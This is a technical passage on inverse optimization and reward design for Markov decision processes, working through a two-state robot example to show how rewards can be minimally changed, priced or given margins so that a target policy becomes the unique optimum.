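All this assumes that the designer knows the constraints of the forward problem. If the matrix G is unknown too, the conditions contain products of unknown entries of G and unknown entries of y. Such conditions are bilinear, meaning that they are linear in either set of unknowns when the other is fixed, but not in both together. The same would happen if the robot's designer could choose the discount factor as well as the reward. The target's value in s2 satisfies v(s2) = c + γv(s2), and both γ and v(s2) would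 be unknown. Bilinear problems are generally not convex, so a method that improves a solution step by step may stop at one that is not the best.

Integer problems, where some of the variables must be whole numbers, are difficult for a different reason. Suppose an agent maximises x, where x is a whole number no larger than 1.5. The best choice is 1, but the linear dual leaves out the whole-number requirement and gives a bound of 1.5. This gap never closes, so the strong duality test would wrongly reject the optimal choice. Integer problems do have an exact dual, but its unknown is a function instead of a short list of numbers. Chan and colleagues explain that the resulting inverse problem has exponentially many variables and constraints. The usual alternative is to return to comparing the target with other decisions, adding them to the list as needed.

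Elhedhli and Okur instead accept a small gap between the target and the optimum, and try to minimise it. They tested two versions of their method on 177 problems. At least one version found costs that put the target within 1% of optimal in 95% of the problems, and within 0.001% in 68%.

Choosing one action in each state is also a discrete decision, but MDPs don't have this difficulty. The corners of the set of occupancy measures correspond to deterministic policies, so some deterministic policy achieves the linear program's best value.

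### The inverse MDP

In an MDP, the occupancy measure **d** takes the place of x, and the state values v take the place of y. Suppose the target is a deterministic policy π and every state has a positive chance of being the starting state. The target's occupancy measure is then positive exactly where the agent takes the target action, so complementary slackness requires equality there. A reward r makes π optimal if there are values v such that

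v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state s and action a,
v(s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) when a = π(s).

The equalities make v the value of the target policy. The inequalities mean that the agent can't gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the target policy. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are 20 equalities and 60 inequalities. The designer can write them from the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

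In *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences*, Erkin, Bailey and colleagues (2010) proposed the inverse MDP as a method for estimating how much patients value different states of health without asking them abstract questions. They assumed that patients maximise their expected quality-adjusted life years, which count time in poor health for less than time in good health. They looked for health values that would make the patients' observed decisions optimal, and illustrated the method with the timing of liver transplants from living donors.

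The designer can also apply these constraints to a reward built from features. Dong writes the reward as a weighted sum of known features, which keeps the constraints linear in the unknown weights.

Kim and colleagues use strong duality instead. They keep the inequalities but replace the equalities with a single equation,

(1−γ) μ0·v = r·**d̂**,

where **d̂** is the target's occupancy measure. This is equivalent to the equalities if every state can be a starting state. Otherwise it is weaker, because it doesn't require the target action to be best in states the target policy never visits.

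Suppose the robot always starts in its dock, s2. Then the target policy never visits s1, and Kim and colleagues' conditions reduce to a + d ≤ 2c and 2d ≤ 3c − b. The existing reward (3, 0, 2, 0) satisfies both, since 3 ≤ 4 and 0 ≤ 6, so the designer doesn't need to change it. But if someone carried the robot to the doorway, it would stay there. A designer who wants to prevent that should use the equalities for every state.

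Neither version stays linear if the designer leaves part of the target open. If two actions are acceptable in some state, the designer doesn't know in advance which should get the equality. In general, if parts of x̂ are unknown, complementary slackness multiplies them by slacks that are also unknown. Chan and colleagues describe how to rewrite such problems with yes-or-no variables, but this turns them into integer problems. This is consistent with Banihashem and colleagues' proof that finding the smallest change to a reward is NP-hard when the target is a list of admissible actions.

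### The robot's two inequalities

For the robot, the equalities for the target actions are

v(s1) = b + 0.5 v(s2),
v(s2) = c + 0.5 v(s2).

They give v(s2) = 2c and v(s1) = b + c. The inequalities for the other two actions are

v(s1) ≥ a + 0.5 v(s1),
v(s2) ≥ d + 0.5 v(s1).

Substituting the values gives

2a ≤ b + c,
2d ≤ 3c − b.

These are the two conditions we found by comparing policies. The robot earns 2a by standing in the doorway forever, and b + c by going to its dock and staying there. The condition 2d ≤ 3c − b means the robot can't gain by leaving the dock once and coming straight back.

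Under the existing reward (3, 0, 2, 0), 2a is 6 and b + c is 2, so the reward violates 2a ≤ b + c by 4. It satisfies 2d ≤ 3c − b with 6 to spare. The designer therefore has to make the doorway less attractive compared with the trip to the dock. Lowering a, raising b or raising c would each help, so the designer needs another criterion to choose among them.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

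Ng and Russell's condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* looks different because it contains no values. It applies to rewards that depend only on the state, so r has one entry per state. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes the target action in every state, and P_a the matrix when it takes an alternative action a.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the condition step by step. The target policy's values satisfy v = r + γP_π v, so v = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is less than 1. The agent receives the same reward in its current state whatever it does, so only the value of the next state matters when it compares actions. The target is therefore optimal when P_π v ≥ P_a v in every state. Substituting for v gives

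(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every alternative action a.

This is the inverse MDP again, with the values eliminated using the equalities. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) also describe the condition as necessary and sufficient in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Elhedhli and Okur show that the same elimination works for linear programs in general when x̂ is a corner. They solve the equalities for y and substitute the result into the inequalities.

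If the robot earns r1 in s1 and r2 in s2, the target's values are v(s1) = r1 + r2 and v(s2) = 2r2. The target action leads to s2 from either state, while the alternative leads to s1. Ng and Russell's condition is therefore 2r2 ≥ r1 + r2 in both states, which simplifies to r2 ≥ r1. Setting a = b = r1 and c = d = r2 in the robot's two inequalities gives the same result.

Eliminating the values leaves fewer unknowns but can make the constraints more complicated. In a large grid, each state leads directly to only a few others, so each original constraint involves only a few values. After the elimination, a constraint may involve the reward in every state the agent could eventually reach. This is manageable for problems of moderate size. Zhu and colleagues solved a 16 × 16 grid with five actions in 1.65 seconds, using a program that also favours large margins and rewards with few non-zero entries.

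### The zero reward

A reward of zero for every action satisfies all of these constraints. For the robot, both inequalities become 0 ≤ 0, so the target policy is optimal, but so is every other policy. Any reward that is equal for every state and action also makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues rule out the zero reward by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, but a small equal reward for every state-action pair still satisfies the constraints. They warn that a solver given only the optimality constraints may return such a reward.

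Komanduru and Honorio describe a class of problems in which no non-zero state reward makes the target optimal. This class seems to be empty, because giving every state the same non-zero reward always satisfies Ng and Russell's condition. In some problems, though, no reward makes the target better than the alternatives. This happened with the robot when the target was to move in both states and the reward depended only on its position.

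Ties can also occur under non-constant rewards. In Zhu and colleagues' grid, the optimal policy they computed from the recovered reward matched the target in 94% of states. Since the constraints guarantee that the target is optimal, the other 6% probably had ties. According to *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the target is the only optimal policy exactly when all of Ng and Russell's inequalities are strict.

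## Changing an existing reward as little as possible

One way to choose between lowering a, raising b and raising c is to stay as close as possible to the robot's existing reward, (3, 0, 2, 0). That reward may reflect judgements that the target policy leaves out, such as how bad each mistake is, and changing it may cost money. If r⁰ is the existing reward, the minimal-perturbation problem is

minimise ‖r − r⁰‖ over all rewards r and values v that satisfy the inverse MDP's constraints.

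Only the objective is new. The symbol ‖·‖ stands for a norm, a measure of the overall size of a list of numbers. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the changes, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value.

### Solving the problem

Absolute values aren't linear, but a standard trick removes them. We write each change as α − β, where neither α nor β can be negative, and minimise the sum of all the αs and βs. In the best solution at least one of each pair is zero, because otherwise we could reduce the sum by lowering both equally, so α + β is the size of the change. For the L∞ norm, we add one unknown, require every α + β to be no larger than it, and minimise it. This is how Ahuja and Orlin show that the inverse of a linear program is also a linear program under either norm. With 20 states and 4 actions, the L1 version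 has 180 unknowns and 80 optimality constraints, which is very small for a modern solver. The L2 norm gives a convex quadratic program instead, as in Burton and Toint's work on road networks.

Ahuja and Orlin also describe what the solution looks like. Suppose the designer has already decided on the values v. The reduced cost of an action is then

k(s,a) = v(s) − r⁰(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′),

which is the amount by which the action falls short of the state's value under the existing reward. The target action must have a reduced cost of zero, so the designer adds k to its reward, which lowers the reward if k is negative. Any other action may fall short, so its reward stays the same if k is positive or zero. If k is negative, the action is too attractive, and the designer lowers its reward by the size of k. The only remaining problem is to choose the values that make these corrections as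 small as possible.

For the robot, if we start from the current optimal values, v(s1) = 6 and v(s2) = 4, the only correction is to raise b by 4. If we keep v(s2) at 4 and reduce v(s1), each unit of reduction shrinks the correction to b by 1 but requires lowering a by half a unit. The total change is 1 + v(s1)/2, which is smallest at v(s1) = 2. There, b doesn't change and a falls by 2. No other choice of v(s2) does better, so the smallest total change is 2.

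For shortest paths, the planner could use the labels from the original problem without searching for better ones. The dual of the inverse problem explains the difference. Under the L1 norm, the smallest total change equals the most the agent could gain, under the existing reward, by departing from the target's occupancy measure when no entry may change by more than 1. The balance equations still apply, and the entries for non-target actions can't go below zero, but the entries for target actions can. The robot's best departure adds 1 to d(s1,stay) and subtracts 0.5 from each of the two target entries. This gains 3 and loses 1, so the smallest total change is 2. In the road problem, the traffic on each road is already between 0 and 1, so the limit on changes has no effect and the dual is the ordinary shortest-path problem.

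Under the L∞ norm, the limit applies to the sum of all the movements rather than to each one separately. The robot can then make only half the same departure, adding 0.5 once and subtracting 0.25 twice, which gains 1. So the smallest possible value for the largest change is 1.

Ahuja and Orlin extend the result beyond linear programs. If we can solve a forward problem with a linear objective in polynomial time, then under mild conditions we can also solve its inverse in polynomial time for the L1 or L∞ norm. The proof uses the ellipsoid algorithm, which needs only a way to find a violated constraint. We can find one by solving the forward problem under a trial objective. If the solution beats the target, it violates the constraint that the target be at least as good as every other decision. The guarantee is mainly theoretical, because the proof doesn't lead to a fast, specialised algorithm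 like the one for road networks.

### What each norm does to the reward

The three norms lead to different rewards for the robot:

| Norm | Change to (a, b, c, d) | New reward | Size of the change in that norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (−2, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| L2 | (−4/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0) | (5/3, 2/3, 8/3, 0) | 1.63 |
| L∞ | (−1, 1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 3, 0) | 1 |

The existing reward violates 2a ≤ b + c by 4. Lowering a by 1 reduces the violation by 2, while raising b or c by 1 reduces it by only 1. Minimizing the L1 norm of the change therefore changes only a. The L2 norm penalizes large changes disproportionately, so minimizing it spreads the change over a, b and c in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1. The L∞ norm counts only the largest change, so once a has been lowered by 1, raising b and c by 1 doesn't increase the norm.

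The sizes in the last column cannot be compared with one another, because each norm measures change differently. The L∞ solution keeps the largest single change as small as possible, but its total change is 3, compared with 2 for the L1 solution.

A designer who has to review or justify every change will probably prefer L1, which tends to alter few entries. L∞ makes more sense if every entry of the existing reward is a rough figure with about the same error, and the designer wants to know whether some reward within that error would produce the target behaviour. L2 is a compromise, and its closest reward is always unique, while the other two norms can leave several equally close rewards. Under L∞, for example, the designer could also move d by up to 1 in either direction without increasing the size of the largest change.

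Under all three rewards, staying in the doorway is also optimal for the robot, because 2a and b + c are equal. Both are 2 under the L1 reward, 3.33 under the L2 reward and 4 under the L∞ reward. A tie like this always occurs when the existing reward doesn't already make the target optimal. If the new reward satisfied every constraint with room to spare, the designer could move it slightly closer to the existing one and still satisfy them all, so it wouldn't be the closest. To remove the tie, the designer has to require a margin, which means changing the existing reward a little more.

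The designer can also add weights and limits to the problem without making it harder to solve. *Inverse Optimization, Part I* (Ahuja and Orlin, 1998) allows each coefficient its own weight, so that changes to some entries count more than changes to others. Suppose a safety team set the doorway reward a, and the designer gives changes to a three times the weight of other changes. Under the weighted L1 norm, lowering a by 2 now counts as 6, while raising b and c by a total of 4 counts as 4, so the designer would leave a unchanged. Limits can, for example, allow rewards to go up but not down. The smallest unweighted total change for the robot is then 4 instead of 2.

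Ahuja and Orlin suggest using the size of the smallest change to measure how far a decision is from optimal. In this sense, a decision is within ε% of optimal if changing each cost by at most ε% of its original value can make the decision optimal. For the robot, the figure is 50%, because the designer has to lower a from 3 to 1.5 and raise c from 2 to 3. This measure is useful when the designer knows the original numbers only approximately. If they could easily be wrong by 10%, a target within 5% of optimal could be optimal under the true numbers.

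They also apply the idea to problems with several objectives, where the decision-maker combines the objectives using weights. The inverse problem is to find the smallest change to the weights that makes a proposed solution optimal. A designer who has chosen weights for speed, safety and cost in a driving task could use the same method, changing three weights instead of a separate reward for every state and action.

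None of these norms measures how much a change to the reward affects behaviour. Adding 10 to each of the robot's four rewards is a change of 40 in the L1 norm, but it doesn't alter the ranking of any two policies. Lowering *a* by slightly more than 2 is a much smaller change, and it makes the robot leave the doorway.

### Setting tolls

Tolls show why the norm and the limits matter. In the four-town network, if the planner can charge tolls but can't pay subsidies, the smallest total toll that makes the route through C a cheapest one is 3, divided in any way between the two roads through B. To keep the largest single toll as small as possible, the planner charges 1.5 on each. If the planner can also pay subsidies, the largest change falls to 0.75, with a toll of 0.75 on each road through B and a subsidy of 0.75 on each road through C.

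Ahuja and Orlin are mainly interested in congested networks, where the travel time on a road depends on how many drivers use it. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads. The long road always takes 60 minutes, and the short road takes 0.06 minutes for each driver on it. If everyone uses the short road, it also takes 60 minutes, and nobody can save time by switching. The average journey is shortest when 500 drivers use each road. The short road then takes 30 minutes, and the average falls to 45. But without a toll, the drivers on the long road would switch to the short one.

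The planner can take this split as the target and fix the travel times at their values under it, 30 and 60 minutes. The inverse problem is then to make the two roads equally good for drivers, and the smallest toll that does so is one they value at 30 minutes. The tie is necessary here because drivers use both roads only if neither is better. If too many drivers chose the short road, it would slow down and some would move back. When the robot's two options are tied, nothing similar pushes it out of the doorway.

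Planners can use the same approach when one company controls all the traffic. Ahuja and Orlin mention a railway scheduling problem in which the planner looks for costs that make a target flow of trains optimal.

### Paying an agent from a limited budget

If the designer changes the reward by making payments, the sum of the changes may be a poor measure of what the designer will spend. Suppose the robot's designer can only add bonuses. A bonus of 4 for moving out of the doorway or a bonus of 4 for each step spent staying in the dock would be enough to make the target policy optimal, and the two changes have the same size under every norm. But under the target policy, the robot collects the doorway bonus at most once, and only if it starts in the doorway, so the expected discounted payment is 2. The robot collects the dock bonus at every step once it is in the dock, so the expected discounted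 payment is 6.

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, minimise the expected payment directly. In their model, an interested party, such as a teacher or an online retailer, wants an agent to follow a particular policy and can attach non-negative payments to states. The agent maximises its own reward plus the payments. The expected discounted payment under the target policy must stay within a budget, and the target policy must beat its alternatives by a small margin. If the interested party knows the agent's own reward, it can find the payments with the lowest expected total by solving a linear program.

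The budget rules out some policies. If the robot's designer can add reward only for being in a state, the dock has to give 4 more reward per step than the doorway, which requires a budget of 6. With a budget of 5, the designer couldn't induce the target policy this way, although rewarding the right action would require only 2.

The problem becomes much harder if the interested party doesn't have a particular policy in mind. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) considers an interested party that has its own reward and wants the policy that does best on it, among those the budget can induce. This is NP-hard, and the proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In the proof, the agent passes a series of items and can take or leave each one. The agent loses reward equal to the weight of each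 item it takes, so the interested party has to add that much reward to get the item's value. Dividing the budget among the items is then the same as choosing what to pack.

Zhang and Parkes solve this version with a mixed integer program, which has a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state. They tested it on a simulated child who is walking home from school but would rather go to the park and stay there. The parents' budget was usually too small to bring the child straight home, but large enough to bring the child home after a visit to the park. On a desktop computer of the time, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds and problems with 20 states took 4 to 7 minutes. The solving time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of states.

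In practice, the interested party often doesn't know the agent's own reward. Observing the agent's behaviour narrows it down to the rewards that would make that behaviour optimal, but this isn't enough to set a payment. As Zhang and Parkes point out, a discount of five dollars won't sell a car, so the interested party needs to know the size of the agent's rewards as well as which behaviour they favour. They propose learning this by experiment:

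1. Choose a reward that is consistent with everything the agent has done so far.
2. Compute payments that would produce the target policy if this guess were correct.
3. Offer the payments and observe what the agent does.
4. If the agent does something else, add the constraints that make its new behaviour optimal under its unknown reward plus the payments, and repeat.

Each failure rules out the guess and a region around it. If the guess is always at the centre of mass of the remaining rewards, each failure removes at least 1/e of their volume, or about 37%. The number of rounds therefore grows only with the number of states times the logarithm of the range of possible rewards. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) also gives conditions for logarithmic convergence when the interested party wants a particular policy.

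The exact centre is hard to compute, so Zhang and Parkes also tried a simpler rule that keeps the guess and the resulting reward far from the edges of their allowed regions. In the problems with the child, where the aim was the best policy within the budget, the simpler rule took fewer than 7 rounds on average for every problem size. They also simulated an advertiser trying to influence how a publisher arranges links on a website, and this took around 10 rounds in problems with up to 100 states.

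These results assume that the agent plans well, that its own reward doesn't change, and that it responds only to the current offer. An agent that expected further offers might hold out for a larger bonus. The designer has to learn the agent's reward when adding bonuses for people, or for an agent someone else has trained, but not when writing the entire reward.

### Bounds on the smallest change

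*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives bounds on the size of the change, which a designer can use to estimate it before solving for it. The bounds apply to an agent that maximises its average reward per step. The paper poses the problem as an attack on the agent, but a designer would solve the same optimization. It finds the smallest change to the reward, in any norm of this family, that makes a target policy better than every other policy by at least ε. The paper compares the target only with the policies in its fringe, which it calls neighbours. This leaves a convex problem with linear constraints, and the paper proves that it always has a solution.

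The proof that a solution exists also gives an upper bound on its cost. Leave the rewards for the target actions alone, and consider a neighbour that takes some other action a in state s. Lower the reward for a in s by

χ(s,a) = (the neighbour's return − the target's return + ε) / (how often the neighbour visits s),

or by nothing if this is negative. The neighbour's return falls by the reduction multiplied by how often it visits s, which is just enough to put it ε behind the target. The target never takes a in s, so its own return doesn't change. No other neighbour takes a in s either, so the designer can correct each one separately. The smallest change can't be larger than this one.

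The same argument works with a discount factor, using the scaled returns and the occupancy measure. The robot's current policy of staying in both states is a neighbour of the target. Its return is 2.5, compared with the target's 1.5, and under it the robot spends half of its discounted time in the doorway. With ε at zero, χ is 1/0.5 = 2. The other neighbour, moving in both states, is already worse than the target and needs no correction. The upper bound on the size of the smallest change is therefore 2 under every norm. This is exact for L1, but too high for L2, where the size is 1.63, and for L∞, where it is 1.

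Rakhsha and colleagues also give a lower bound of α/2 times the largest χ, where α measures how much the possible next states overlap for the two state-action pairs that overlap least. If two actions lead to completely different places, as the robot's do, α is zero, so the bound is also zero and therefore uninformative.

With discounting, a different lower bound is more useful. If no reward changes by more than δ, the long-run value of an action can't change by more than δ/(1−γ), so the gap between two actions' values can shrink by at most 2δ/(1−γ). In the doorway, staying is worth 6 and moving is worth 2, so the gap to close is 4. With γ = 0.5, δ must be at least 1, which is the L∞ cost. Small changes can have large effects on patient agents. If γ were 0.99, the same gap would rule out only changes smaller than 0.02.

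An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), covers discounted rewards and also allows changes to the transition probabilities. It minimizes a weighted combination of the two kinds of change. In the paper's simulations, this combined total was smaller when both were changed than when only one was. The robot's designer might put a ramp in the doorway, making it harder to stand still there, and then change the reward by a smaller amount. Changing only the rewards always works, but changing only the transition probabilities doesn't always.

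### Forbidding actions instead of choosing a policy

The minimal-perturbation problem is easy when the designer names one target policy. It becomes much harder when the designer asks only that the agent avoid certain actions, even though more rewards satisfy this weaker requirement and the smallest change can be smaller. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a change within a factor of nearly √(|S||A|) of the smallest possible, where |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs. With 10,000 pairs, that factor is close to 100.

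The problem is hard because the number of admissible policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. For each policy, the designer can solve a convex problem to find the smallest reward change that makes it optimal, but doesn't know in advance which policy needs the least change. The designer also can't choose actions one state at a time, because a policy has to be admissible only in the states it visits, so the action in one state determines where else the reward has to change. The proof shows that a fast algorithm for this problem could also quickly decide whether some sets in a collection of three-element sets together contain every element exactly once, which is a well-known hard problem.

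This difficulty disappears when actions don't affect transitions. The agent then only needs to compare the immediate rewards in each state, so the designer can treat each state separately. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, in each state, the admissible action with the highest original reward needs the smallest change to become optimal. It is also the best admissible action under the original reward, so the designer doesn't have to choose between a small change and good performance.

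Measuring the change with the L2 norm gives a simple rule. In each state, the rule raises the reward of the chosen action to a threshold x and lowers any higher rewards to x. The threshold is correct when the amount added to the chosen action equals the total taken from the others. Suppose two forbidden actions have rewards of 6 and 5, two admissible actions have rewards of 1 and 0, and the chosen action is the one with a reward of 1. The threshold is 4, because the chosen action gains 3 while the forbidden ones lose 2 and 1. The size of this change is √14, or about 3.7. It would be 5 if only the chosen action were changed, by raising it to 6, and about 6.4 if only the two forbidden actions were changed, by lowering them to 1.

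The exact theorem adds a small gap of ε/μ(s) between the chosen action and the threshold, where μ(s) is how often the agent visits state s. The gap is larger in states the agent rarely visits, because a mistake there has less effect on its overall return.

For the general problem, Banihashem and colleagues use a local search. They score each admissible policy by the cost of making it optimal, minus a constant λ times its return under the original reward, so lower scores are better. The search starts with the admissible policy that has the highest original return. It then forbids one of that policy's actions, finds the best policy that remains, and switches to it if the score improves. It stops when forbidding any single action would not improve the score. The final policy never scores worse than the starting one, but it may not be the best.

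They compared this method with two simpler ones in three small environments, with λ = 1. The first picks the admissible policy with the highest return under the original reward. The second measures how far each admissible policy's actions fall short of the original optimum in long-run value, and picks the policy whose largest shortfall in any state it visits is smallest, because a small shortfall suggests a low cost.

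| Environment | Highest original return | Smallest value gap | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff environment, the agent must not step onto the edge. The local search keeps the policy it starts with, which takes a longer, safer path to the goal. The policy with the smallest value gap moves back and forth between the starting square and the one below it. It stays off the edge but never reaches the goal.

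The action hacking environment has goals worth 50, 10 and 5, and the designer forbids the action leading to the first because someone might tamper with it. The local search sends the agent to the goal worth 5, since directing it to the one worth 10 would require a much larger change to the reward. In the grass and mud environment, the search also accepts a lower return in exchange for a smaller change. Whether this is a good trade depends on λ, which the designer must choose. If changing the reward only means editing a program, the designer may have little reason to give up performance to keep the change small. If the change is a payment, λ should reflect how much the designer would pay for a better result.

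## Making the desired behaviour the only optimum

The smallest changes to the robot's reward leave staying in the doorway tied with the target policy. To break the tie, the designer has to decide how much further to change the reward.

### Why the smallest change produces a tie

For a linear objective, the inverse-feasible set is a cone, so multiplying any reward in it by a positive number gives another reward in it. It is called the normal cone of the target, and it contains every direction in which the target is the furthest point of the allowed set. The robot's cone has two flat faces. The target ties with staying in both states on the face 2a = b + c, and with moving in both states on the face 2d = 3c − b. The existing reward lies outside the cone, so the closest reward in the cone is on one of these faces.

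*Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) states that, for linear programs in general, a decision is optimal exactly when the cost vector lies in the decision's cone, and is the only optimal decision exactly when the cost vector lies in the cone's interior. For the robot, the interior is the set of rewards with 2a < b + c and 2d < 3c − b.

To see why, suppose that another policy ties with the target. An arbitrarily small change can make that policy better than the target, by raising the reward where the policy spends more time than the target and lowering the reward where it spends less. So the reward can't be in the interior of the cone. Conversely, suppose the target beats every other corner of the allowed set. There are finitely many corners, so it beats them all by at least some positive amount. The target then stays optimal under any small enough change to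 the reward, so the reward is in the interior. The cone has an interior only if the target is a corner, so only a deterministic policy can be the unique optimum.

Few rewards produce ties. Ahmadi and colleagues show that ties occur only on a finite number of hyperplanes, which are flat surfaces with one dimension fewer than the space around them. If the allowed set is bounded, a reward drawn at random from a continuous distribution has a unique optimum with probability one. Minimizing the change, however, leads the designer to a reward on one of these hyperplanes. A tiny random adjustment would then break the robot's tie, but half the time in favour of the doorway.

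Requiring strict inequalities doesn't help either, because then there is no smallest change. Lowering a by 2.1, 2.01 or 2.001 works, but lowering it by 2 doesn't, so the designer has to choose a margin.

### Margin per action and margin in total return

A margin per action requires that, in every state, the long-run value of the target action exceeds that of any other action by at least m. The inequalities of the inverse MDP become

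v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) + m for every state s and every action a other than π(s),

and they are still linear. They mean that the target would remain optimal even if someone added m to the reward of every other action.

A margin in total return requires the target policy's return to exceed that of every other deterministic policy by at least ε. Rakhsha and colleagues use this condition and call a policy that meets it ε-robust optimal. The condition can't extend to randomized policies, because one that departs from the target with a small enough probability loses less than ε.

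If a policy differs from the target in one state, its return is lower by the gap between the two actions' values multiplied by how often the policy visits that state. The robot spends half its discounted time in the doorway if it stays in both states, so a gap of 0.5 there gives a margin of 0.25 in return. For a policy that visits the state only 1% of the time, the same margin would require a gap of 25.

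The difference between a margin in return and a margin per action matters most for states that the agent rarely or never reaches. If the robot always started in its dock, a policy of staying in both states would earn exactly what the target policy earns, so no reward could create a margin in return. A margin per action would still apply in the doorway. It also protects against errors in learning, since an agent whose estimates of the optimal long-run values are all off by less than m/2 still picks the target action in every state.

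A margin of ε in return limits how often a learning agent departs from the target. For agents that maximise their average reward, Rakhsha and colleagues give a bound on the expected number of departures. The bound is proportional to 1/ε times the sum of the agent's expected regret and a term that doesn't grow with time. Regret is the reward the agent loses compared with earning the best average reward from the start. Doubling ε halves the bound if the regret stays the same. Doubling every reward doesn't lower the bound, because it doubles the regret as well as ε, so the margin matters only relative to the size of the rewards.

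### The price of a margin

In the doorway, the value of moving exceeds the value of staying by (b + c)/2 − a. Under the existing reward this is −2. To raise it to m, the designer has to increase b + c − 2a by 4 + 2m, where the tie alone required an increase of 4. The changes keep the same proportions as before and become larger:

| Norm | Cost of margin m | Cost at m = 0 | Cost at m = 0.5 | Reward at m = 0.5 |
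|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 + m | 2 | 2.5 | (0.5, 0, 2, 0) |
| L2 | (4 + 2m)/√6 | 1.63 | 2.04 | (1.33, 0.83, 2.83, 0) |
| L∞ | 1 + m/2 | 1 | 1.25 | (1.75, 1.25, 3.25, 0) |

A margin of 0.5 makes the change 25% larger under every norm. In the dock, the target action is already ahead by 3, so no change is needed there for any margin m up to 3. A margin of 0.5 in total return would need a gap of 1 in the doorway, which requires a change with an L1 norm of 3.

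Each additional unit of margin requires the same additional change to the reward, so the optimization doesn't determine a best margin m. The designer has to choose m using other information, such as the size of the errors the agent is likely to make.

### Making the margin as large as possible

A designer with no existing reward worth keeping can maximise the margin instead of fixing it in advance, as Ng and Russell did in their work on inverse reinforcement learning. For each state, they took the gap between the value of the target action and that of the best alternative. They maximised the sum of these gaps minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, and kept every reward within a fixed limit. The λ term is a penalty that favours rewards with few non-zero entries.

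They used rewards that depend only on the state, but we can apply the same objective to the robot's four rewards. The two gaps add up to 2c − a − d. If each reward must lie between −1 and 1, the solution depends on λ:

| Penalty | Reward (a, b, c, d) | Gap in the doorway | Gap in the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 1 | (−1, 0, 1, −1) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| λ between 1 and 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
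| λ above 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

With a moderate penalty, the robot earns 1 for each step it stays in its dock. If the penalty is too high, the solution is a reward of zero everywhere. Another weakness is that only the sum of the gaps counts, so the best solution can leave a tie in one state if that allows larger gaps elsewhere.

*Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Scroccaro, Atasoy and Esfahani, 2025) uses the smallest margin instead of the sum. It defines the incenter as the direction in the cone that makes the largest angle with the nearest direction outside it. Among rewards of length 1, the incenter is the one whose nearest face is as far away as possible.

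This definition leads to a convex problem whenever the cone has an interior. In the notation of reward design, the designer solves

minimise ‖r‖ subject to r·(**d̂** − **d**) ≥ ‖**d̂** − **d**‖ for every alternative **d**,

using the L2 norm, and then rescales the solution to length 1. Here **d̂** is the target's occupancy measure, and each **d** is the occupancy measure of another deterministic policy. The target must therefore beat each alternative by an amount proportional to how different their behaviour is. An alternative that rarely departs from the target only has to lose by a little.

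For the robot, we can find the incenter by hand. The vectors (−2, 1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 3, −2) point straight into the cone from its two faces. If we scale each to length 1, add them and scale the result to length 1, we get about

(a, b, c, d) = (−0.52, 0.09, 0.78, −0.34).

The robot loses reward for staying in the doorway or leaving its dock, and earns most of its reward for staying in the dock. This reward is 0.78 away from both faces, so any change to it with an L2 norm below 0.78 leaves the target as the only optimum.

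The incenter calculation doesn't use the existing reward. The existing reward gave the robot 3 for standing in the doorway, while the incenter gives it a penalty. The L2 distance between the two rewards is 3.7, compared with 1.63 for the smallest change that makes the target optimal. Scaling the incenter up or down barely reduces this distance, because the two rewards are almost at right angles to each other.

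Scroccaro and colleagues also allow the designer to replace ‖r‖ with the squared distance from a prior estimate of the objective. If we use the existing reward as the prior, we again look for the smallest change, but now with a margin for each alternative. For the robot, the solution lies at a distance of 1 inside the nearest face. The change has an L2 norm of 2.63, exactly 1 more than the change that only produces a tie.

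### Computing the incenter and testing it

The convex problem has one constraint for each alternative, which is manageable only when there are few of them. For larger problems, Scroccaro and colleagues soften the constraints, so that the solution may violate them at a price, and solve the softened problem step by step. Applied to a single target policy, each round of their algorithm works as follows:

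1. Find the alternative with the highest total of its return under the current reward and its distance from the target.
2. Raise the reward for actions that the target takes more often than this alternative, and lower it for actions that the target takes less often.
3. Shrink the reward slightly to keep it small.

The search in step 1 is easy if we measure distance by the share of discounted time a policy spends on non-target actions. The distance then acts as a bonus of 1 for each non-target action, so the designer only has to solve an ordinary MDP. The requirement also becomes a margin of 1 per action.

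The error of the averaged solution shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, or to 1/T if the term that keeps the reward small is sufficiently curved. The search in step 1 can be approximate, but this adds its average error to the error bound. If there are many observed decisions, the algorithm can pick one at random in each round. In tests on problems with 20 yes-or-no variables, the random choice, the approximate search and a different update rule each made the algorithm faster.

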